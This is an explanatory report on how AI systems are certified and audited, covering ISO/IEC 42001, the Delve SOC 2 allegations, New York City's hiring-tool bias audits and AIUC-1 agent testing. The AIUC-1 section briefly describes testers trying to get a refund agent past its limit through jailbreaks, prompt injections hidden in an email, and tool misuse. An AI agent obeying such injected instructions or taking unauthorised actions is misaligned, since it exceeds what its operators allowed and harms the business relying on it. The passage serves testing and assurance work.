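The company with the medicines chatbot decides to accept up to 2 harmful answers, such as ones that recommend a dangerous dose, in every 1,000. Managers approve the figure and write down their reasons. Each quarter, staff put 1,000 questions to the chatbot, grade the answers and discuss the results. In the latest round they find one harmful answer, which is within the limit.

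An auditor would see documented criteria, a named manager, four reviews a year and results that meet the objective, so the company conforms. But if the public asks 2 million questions a month, 1 harmful answer in 1,000 adds up to 2,000 a month.

The true number may be much higher. With one harmful answer in a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 5.6 per 1,000, or more than 11,000 harmful answers a month. This range also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. Staff may write clear questions about one drug at a time, while a worried parent may ask about two drugs, misspell both names and leave out the child's weight.

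The auditor could still find that the company fails to conform if it skipped its reviews, or if it assessed the consequences for itself but not for patients. The company must also choose measurement methods that produce valid results, so a demanding auditor could object to the small sample or the tidy questions. Its objectives must take account of legal requirements as well. But the standard contains no stricter number that the auditor could substitute for the company's own.

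Suppose a rival tolerates only 1 harmful answer in 10,000. It tests its chatbot on 20,000 questions and finds four harmful answers, twice its limit. That rate is one-fifth of the first company's. But under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors check, among other things, whether a client has met its own objectives, so the safer company has more to explain. It could improve the chatbot, or raise its tolerance and document the reasons. A company that wants an easy audit therefore has some incentive to set modest goals.

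### What certification may still achieve

The standard obliges a company to decide who is responsible for its AI before anything goes wrong, and following it produces records. If the medicines chatbot harmed someone, investigators could use the event logs, the risk assessment and the minutes of the quarterly reviews to establish what the managers knew and who accepted the risk. Records also mattered in the PIP case, where the purchasing figures could have exposed the fraud. A company may find a written tolerance of 2 in 1,000 hard to defend in court, which gives it a reason to choose a lower one.

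Annex A also includes a channel for staff to raise concerns about an AI system. Under the accompanying guidance, the channel should offer confidentiality or anonymity, protect people from reprisals and let concerns reach management quickly. An engineer who thinks the medicines test is too easy could use it to complain.

The standard gives buyers a common vocabulary. A hospital can ask ten suppliers for their statements of applicability and compare them control by control, instead of sending out ten questionnaires. BSI's *AI management system certification* (2024) also says that the standard makes companies more accountable and efficient, but this is a marketing brochure from a firm that sells the certificates.

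The effect of certification on AI safety is harder to establish. The earliest certified companies are only now nearing the end of their first three-year cycle, so the best evidence comes from older management standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

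In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001, an environmental management standard meant to protect outsiders, complied better with government regulations. Neither study was an experiment, and well-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the standard.

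The environmental result is more encouraging for AI because it concerns harm to people outside the company. But those factories also faced legal pollution limits enforced by government inspectors, whereas the medicines company has set its own limit and does its own measuring. The ISO 14001 result is therefore better evidence for a management standard combined with regulation than for a management standard alone.

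### The AI Act and the NIST framework

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. A common explanation, which is partly right, is that the standard protects the company's objectives while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The standard ties risks to the company's AI objectives and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the standard also requires companies to assess consequences for individuals and society.

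A more important difference is that the standard leaves the final decision about risk to the company, which chooses the scope, writes the risk criteria, explains which controls it left out and accepts the remaining risk. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system also makes the first judgement about acceptable risk, but a public authority can disagree, order changes and impose a fine. The provider cannot exclude a product from the law by narrowing the scope. NABCB also notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

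The letters EN in a standard's number may confuse buyers. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May with EN in its number. Those letters alone do not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which requires a citation in the Official Journal.

In the United States, many companies use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: "govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "map" (understanding a system and the people it affects), "measure" (testing and tracking its risks) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). A company could use the framework to plan much the same work as under ISO/IEC 42001. Like that standard,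 it does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable.

NIST offers its framework for free and issues no certificates for it. A company can adopt the parts it finds useful and say it follows the framework without anyone checking. It can also pay for an outside assessment, as Google Cloud did when it hired the consultancy Coalfire to assess its AI against both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Google now has a certificate for the ISO standard, which its certifier can suspend. It has no certificate for the NIST framework, so a customer who wants to know whether Google still follows that framework has to ask Google.

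## Delve and the market for audits

Delve is an American start-up that helps companies get through security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of supplying fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for hundreds of clients. Delve denies this, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it. Competitors wrote many of the articles about the dispute, so the accusation, Delve's reply and the accountancy profession's guidance are more useful sources.

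Two students left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They went through Y Combinator, an accelerator that trains and invests in start-ups, and promised that AI would cut months of compliance work to days. Delve's press page lists a $32 million investment in July 2025, led by Insight Partners, at a $300 million valuation.

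### What a SOC 2 report is

A bank that wants to buy a chatbot service will often ask the seller for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A licensed accountant examines the controls that protect customers' data, such as limits on who can open a database, and gives an opinion on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. The examination can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning the system handles data completely and correctly. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often several months.

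Interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. Companies still advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". Pawlicki compares the level of assurance to that of a financial audit. Two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things examined, so a reader needs the report itself rather than a badge.

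The company being audited describes its own system and lists its controls. The accountant must decide how to test them, record the results and write the opinion. The main accusation against Delve is that it also did the accountant's part.

### The leaked reports

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak but assured clients that their reports were valid, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. An employee of one client then compared notes with people at other clients and published the results on the newsletter platform Substack.

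DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. All but one contained the same clumsy sentence about security software that scans devices automatically. The 259 Type II reports also had identical tests and results. In every one, the auditor supposedly could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. Another result was missing the same word in all 259 reports: "because there no security incidents reported".

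A harmless template could explain the shared wording, but it is hard to believe that none of 259 companies lost a customer. If each had only a 5% chance of losing one during its audit period, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about one in 600,000.

Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its system. DeepDelver also found drafts for companies with names such as "sdf", apparently typed in to test a script that generated the reports. One draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

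The post also says that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings, and that DeepDelver's company, as a Delve client, adopted minutes for a meeting that never happened. The audit took the company about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee, while doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours. DeepDelver admits that the company knowingly adopted false policies and said nothing when Delve's software gave a customer false answers. This admission goes against the writer's own interest, which makes the account more credible, but the writer is anonymous and has an obvious motive to blame Delve. The analysis of the leaked files is stronger evidence than the personal story because DeepDelver posted copies of the files that others can check.

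### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports. Delve says it collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. According to Delve, the auditors supply the report templates, and other compliance platforms also offer ready-made policies and minutes that customers are supposed to correct. The company says it has more than 1,700 customers.

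Both sides agree that Delve gave customers templates and draft reports, but they disagree about whether an auditor did any real work afterwards. Delve's explanation accounts well for identical lists of controls, since many small software companies need the same ones. It could also account for identical results in a draft, if the auditors replaced them after testing.

DeepDelver anticipated that defence and compared the draft and final reports for Ziina, a payments company. The only difference was the auditor's digital signature, and DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the leak. If that is correct, hundreds of final reports contain results that nobody adapted to the client. It would still be unclear how much of the blame belongs to Delve and how much to the accountants who signed.

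The profession's rules offer little support for Delve's argument about standardisation as it applies to tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as failing to meet professional standards. The article does not name Delve or judge its conduct.

### What happened next

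The Tech reported that Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its programme. In an April blog post quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), Delve repeated that it had "never signed an audit report". It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses.

At least one AI company among Delve's customers had a security failure. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to many language models, advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification on its website. ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. After a malware incident in March 2026, LiteLLM announced that it would repeat both certifications with Vanta, a rival of Delve, and look for independent auditors. TechInformed notes that the announcement did not mention Delve, but that TechCrunch had reported Delve handled the earlier work.

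The incident does not prove that LiteLLM's audit was a sham. Attackers also break into companies with sound controls, and a SOC 2 opinion is not a guarantee against break-ins. To link the incident to a bad audit, an investigator would have to identify the control that failed and show that a competent auditor would have caught the problem.

A lawsuit that commentators have linked to the affair needs similar caution. On 1 April 2026 Lisa Gill sued Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, in a federal court in California. She alleges that Mercor failed to take basic security measures before a data breach. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) blames a "fraudulent compliance startup" in its headline, but Captain Compliance competes with Delve, and Gill did not sue Delve.

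### AI companies among the customers

DeepDelver names several AI companies as Delve clients, including Lovable, whose software builds apps from written instructions, and Bland, which sells AI agents that make phone calls. Such companies may hold customers' source code or recordings of their calls, so a false report on their security could do real damage. Even a good SOC 2 report would not show whether Bland's agent gives callers correct information.

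Not every Delve customer got a template report. Lovable used a different audit firm, and DeepDelver accepts that the firm wrote tests and conclusions specific to Lovable. The description of Lovable's system still contained Delve's standard text, including security measures the auditor had not tested.

Delve also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001. According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform did not support the standard, so the company passed clients to outside consultants who did the work by hand. The leaked files are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 forms, so they are not evidence that anyone faked an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But companies seeking that certificate also choose and pay their auditors, so the same commercial pressures apply.

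### Why a lenient auditor gets the work

Suppose a start-up needs a SOC 2 report to sell its chatbot to a bank and asks two audit firms for quotes. The first charges $20,000, needs six weeks, and will report that three former employees can still log in. The second charges $5,000 and hints that the report will be clean.

The strict firm may be worth the money if the bank reads the report closely, but many buyers only check that a report exists. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights, by the head of a software vendor, describes purchasing teams that demand the report and then move on. The start-up would win the contract with either auditor, so the cheaper one looks like the better deal. Standards can fall this way without any bribery, because the strict firm loses a client and can either become less strict or accept a smaller business, while the lenient firm grows.

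Compliance platforms can make this worse by sending auditors large numbers of clients. An auditor who gets 300 clients a year from one platform, at $2,000 each, risks $600,000 by displeasing the platform, whereas finding fault with an independent client risks only that client's fee. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants about depending on a platform for referrals, accepting its deadlines and letting it set the audit fee as part of a package.

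Accountants had complained about these problems before the Delve accusations. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) quoted a director at the audit firm Schellman, who said that any five reports from some competitors would be identical apart from the client's logo. Established firms have an interest in discrediting cheaper rivals, but the leak contained the kind of report he described.

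Some buyers do question these reports. DeepDelver's company lost several deals after customers asked questions that it could not answer from its report. One question was what its penetration test had found, but the company had never had one. Lenient auditors do best where the buyer is in a hurry or lacks the expertise to ask such questions.

### Evidence from factories and websites

The best test of what happens when firms pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where some polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from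 a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The result held when the researchers compared the same audit firm's work in both groups, so the difference did not come from using more honest firms. Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the rest.

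The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the payment system from that of the repeat measurements. Emissions are also easy to measure twice, because an engineer can return to the chimney. Someone rechecking a SOC 2 audit may find only a screenshot of one laptop's settings.

The Gujarat factories had to be audited. When certification is voluntary, a lax certifier may also attract untrustworthy customers. Benjamin Edelman studied this in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications and Search Results* (2011), using safety data on roughly half a million websites. He classed sites as untrustworthy if they sent spam, spread unwanted software or committed other abuses. About 5.4% of sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

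Economists call this adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that people already trust. If the certifier checks very little, the dubious site can get the seal as easily as the shop. Edelman did not find the same problem with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements. A certificate therefore does not have to attract bad companies if the certifier turns enough of them away.

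### What should have restrained the auditors

In the United States, only licensed accountants may sign a SOC 2 report, and Pawlicki says that anyone else who does so breaks state law. For ISO 27001, accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Defenders of the current system point out that auditors have a lot to lose. But a licence shows that an accountant may do the work, and nobody checks each report before the client receives it. Delve says that the firms in its network are independent and accredited, while DeepDelver alleges that several of them operate from India behind American or British mailbox addresses. An auditor in Delhi can do good work, but customers who paid for a US-based firm would have reason to feel misled.

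Legal liability should be a stronger deterrent to careless auditors. An accountant can be liable even for false claims that a platform makes on the accountant's behalf, according to the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group. But lawsuits usually follow a breach, so an auditor could sign bad reports for years before a court examined one. The victims may also sue the company that lost their data before they sue the auditor, as Gill did. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability themselves.

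Peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work, should catch problems sooner but can miss template reports. Firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme are reviewed once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that signs 500 SOC 2 reports a year would issue 1,500 between reviews. A reviewer who read only one might see nothing wrong, because a template report can look professional until someone compares it with another.

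In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. It advised those who see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, to consider comparing several files, often about five. From June its staff planned to contact review leaders before those leaders inspected firms that do SOC 2 work. A firm that fails its review may have to revise its procedures or let an outsider check its audits. Comparing five reports should expose wholesale copying quickly, but it is less likely to catch an auditor who varies the wording and still tests nothing.

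If DeepDelver's account is right, none of these safeguards stopped hundreds of worthless reports from reaching customers. Delve told clients that the reports became public because someone had made a mistake with a document's sharing settings.

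## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City employers that use certain hiring software must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The city passed this law, Local Law 144, in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, it requires auditors to measure how the software affects people, and the city rather than the company chose the measure. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

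### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or recommend people for a job or a promotion, but only if the employer relies heavily on the result. The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) define this as using the program's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law does not cover software that only schedules interviews.

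The duties apply to employers and employment agencies in the city, including for remote jobs associated with an office there. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, but the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company, but it can still look for a lenient one, as buyers of SOC 2 reports can. It must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Under the New York City Administrative Code (2021), applicants can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from, and the employer has 30 days to answer. They can request a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant.

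A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether to count violations per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

### The impact ratio

Suppose hiring software selects 20% of the men who apply for a job and 15% of the women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 1 for men and 0.75 for women. Auditors must calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category in federal employment reports, and for combinations such as Asian women.

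When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median. If 55% of men and 45% of women scored above it, the impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 55%, or 0.82.

That figure may have little to do with who gets an interview. If an employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, they might be 130 men and 70 women, a ratio of 0.54. Employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a comparison at the median may not reflect how any of them uses it, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published audits.

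Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, complies by publishing it. Federal guidance on employment discrimination does set a threshold. Under its four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The women's selection rate in the first example falls below that threshold.

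Even so, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for these cases, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under its guidance, the agency also considers whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the difference between 20% and 15% is about 2.9 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the software had selected 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the difference would be only 0.9 standard errors. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

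Some auditors have set their own pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio takes no account of who could do the job. A program that chose people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group but be useless for finding good employees. All three measures in the earlier bank example did distinguish between good and bad borrowers, which was possible because a bank eventually learns who repaid. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

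The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little real data for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one audit based on applicant scores from a random-number generator. Such an audit cannot measure the tool's effect on real applicants. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data, however, while 75% used real data and the rest did not make clear which they had used.

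The audits also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about bias in hiring software. The software automatically rejected older applicants, but it could still have had a perfect impact ratio for both race and sex. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. An audit under Local Law 144 would provide figures only for race.

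Another problem is that a single selection can change the ratios sharply when a group is small. Suppose a tool selects 20% of white applicants, the highest rate of any large group, and one of eight Native Hawaiian applicants. The Native Hawaiian ratio is 0.63. If the tool had selected one more of the eight, Native Hawaiians would have had the highest selection rate, and the ratio for white applicants would have fallen to 0.8. The rules therefore let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. These omissions prevent misleading numbers, but applicants from the omitted groups can't learn from the audits how the tools treat their group.

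Many applicants do not state their race or sex. If another 200 applicants in the first example had left the question about sex blank, the true selection rate for women could be as low as 12.5% (if all 200 were women and the software rejected them all) or as high as 29% (if all 200 were women and it selected them all). Gerchick and colleagues found missing answers like these in 83% of audits. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8. They concede that the worst case is unlikely, because it assumes that everyone who left the question blank belonged to the same group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

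Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing the data. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law lets auditors exclude certain periods if they disclose the exclusion. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which gives them larger samples but can hide bias in particular jobs. The following example uses invented numbers.

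| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the economist Sarah Bana says this was "roughly the pattern we found" in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games by the vendor pymetrics, whose software used the results to recommend people. Overall, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11%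 showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions had attracted 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race, and other vendors' tools may behave differently. The study also could not establish whether the games identified good employees. But it does show that a pooled ratio can be well above 0.8 even when there are large gaps in the individual jobs people apply for. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its sample calculation appears to merge all the data, even from different employers.

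### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students might have missed.

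The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the employers had no jobs open in New York at the time, but of the 267 that did, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants. The students could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover how they use it. Some may have been unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor, and some may have hidden an unfavourable audit or posted it where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

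The definition of a covered tool makes it hard to check whether an employer needs an audit. Suppose two banks use the same program to rank applicants. The first gives the ranking more weight than anything else. The second says its recruiters give the ranking and work experience equal weight. If so, only the first needs an audit, even though the program may treat the same woman the same way at both banks. An outsider would have to know how the second bank's recruiters make decisions to check its claim.

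Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio of 0.6 is legal under Local Law 144 but could help a rejected applicant who sues under federal law, and such a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

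Only nine of the 386 ratios in their study were below 0.8, which fits the suspicion that companies publish mainly good results. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one. So some employers publish unfavourable figures, but nobody knows how many others withhold them.

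### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an evaluation of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

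According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. But a gap that large suggests that the department's reviewers missed problems.

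The department had also relied on complaints, and it received two. Applicants can't easily complain about software that nobody has told them about, and those who tried might not have got through. Only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stricter enforcement, although it sells these audits and would benefit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has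 made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also calls for a study of how such tools affect employees. In October 2026 the council held a hearing on a series of AI bills, where the privacy group EPIC testified. More staff and another study may improve enforcement, but they do not set a pass mark or stop employers from deciding whether the law covers them.

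### The case for a narrow measure

Supporters of the law can reply that a narrow measure is better than none. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the law's requirements a "minimum set of bias tests" and have built software that automates them. The calculation is inexpensive enough for a small company and simple enough for an outsider to check. An employer in New York also cannot replace the impact ratio with a more flattering measure, whereas the medicines company in the earlier example could set its own limit on harmful answers and choose how to measure them under ISO/IEC 42001.

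In practice, auditors have not always applied the formula in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if auditors divide by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The researchers could spot the inconsistency because the city had defined the measure. They could also combine results from 11 audit firms, which would have been much harder if each firm had used its own measure.

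Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its most likely benefit is that employers have to discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces the use of biased software, but the human recruiters who replace it may be just as biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

The most serious objection is that a published audit can falsely reassure people. When the law took effect, some news reports said companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, and a vendor later claimed that its audit had ensured this. An applicant who believed such claims might be worse informed than one who had never seen an audit.

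Several of the weaknesses could be fixed while keeping the impact ratio. Wright and colleagues would base coverage on a tool's purpose, so that both banks in the example would need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a public register and keep old versions online. Bommasani and colleagues would have auditors calculate the ratio separately for each position, which is how Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities in pymetrics's data.

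## AIUC-1 and the limits of testing an AI agent

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as paying an invoice or changing a program's code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. While ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's procedures, AIUC-1 also involves attacking the agent itself at least once a quarter to see how it behaves. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 security reports, teamed up with AIUC to offer a review of the business risks of AI.

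### What the standard requires

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reproduces the standard's 51 requirements, most of which call for a safeguard, a policy or a plan. A company must limit the data its agent can reach, restrict it to approved tools, keep logs, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and decide in advance who will respond if the agent causes harm.

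Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts ("hallucinations"), misuse of tools, and any other risks the company has identified.

Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to refund up to $100. A tester might try to persuade it to exceed that limit (a jailbreak), hide an instruction in an email the agent will read (a prompt injection), or simulate a malicious use of one of its tools. AIUC uses a similar example, in which testers try to get an agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions beyond its role.

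The standard calls for less testing where the possible harm is greatest. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main evidence it recommends is test results from the developer of the underlying model. A company that builds its agent on someone else's model can therefore submit that developer's results.

The published requirements set no maximum failure rate. AIUC wants each test report to record the criteria for passing, and leaves the institution using the agent to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The legal AI company Harvey announced in *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026) that it had passed more than 3,000 tests with "zero critical failures". A law firm considering the product should ask how many other failures there were and who decided they were not critical.

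### Who tests and who gets paid

Outside auditors check the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results of the audit and the tests. The company chooses its auditor. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba also lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of controls. AIUC, rather than a national accreditation body, accredits the auditors.

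The holders include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, the coding company Cursor, and Lovable, one of Delve's former clients. The accounting firm KPMG joined them in August 2026, and the financial software company BlackLine in November. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". Other holders were also first in their categories, including Harvey in legal AI, ElevenLabs in voice AI and KPMG among the Big Four accounting firms.

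A certificate also gives a company access to insurance. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, describes an audit bundled with a policy that covers hallucinations, data leaks, intellectual-property claims and mistakes with tools. But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the insurance is a separate product that certified companies may buy. ElevenLabs says its certificate made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy.

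AIUC therefore writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC acknowledged its commercial interest in outside assurance when it wrote to the Financial Stability Board. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

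According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also looks for gaps in a company's safeguards before certification and helps fix them. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving their clients such help, but it does not apply to AIUC-1, which is not an ISO certificate.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better incentive than most auditors have. Its strength depends on AIUC's share of the losses, and Why You Should Join describes the policy as "carrier-backed", which suggests that another insurer carries at least some of the risk. An insurer also has little reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their pensions, few of them may ever find out.

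### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). By this rule, a drug that harms none of 30 patients could still harm one in ten.

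After 3,000 trials without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the agent a million times a day, it could fail anywhere from zero to 1,000 times daily. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 3 million trials without a failure.

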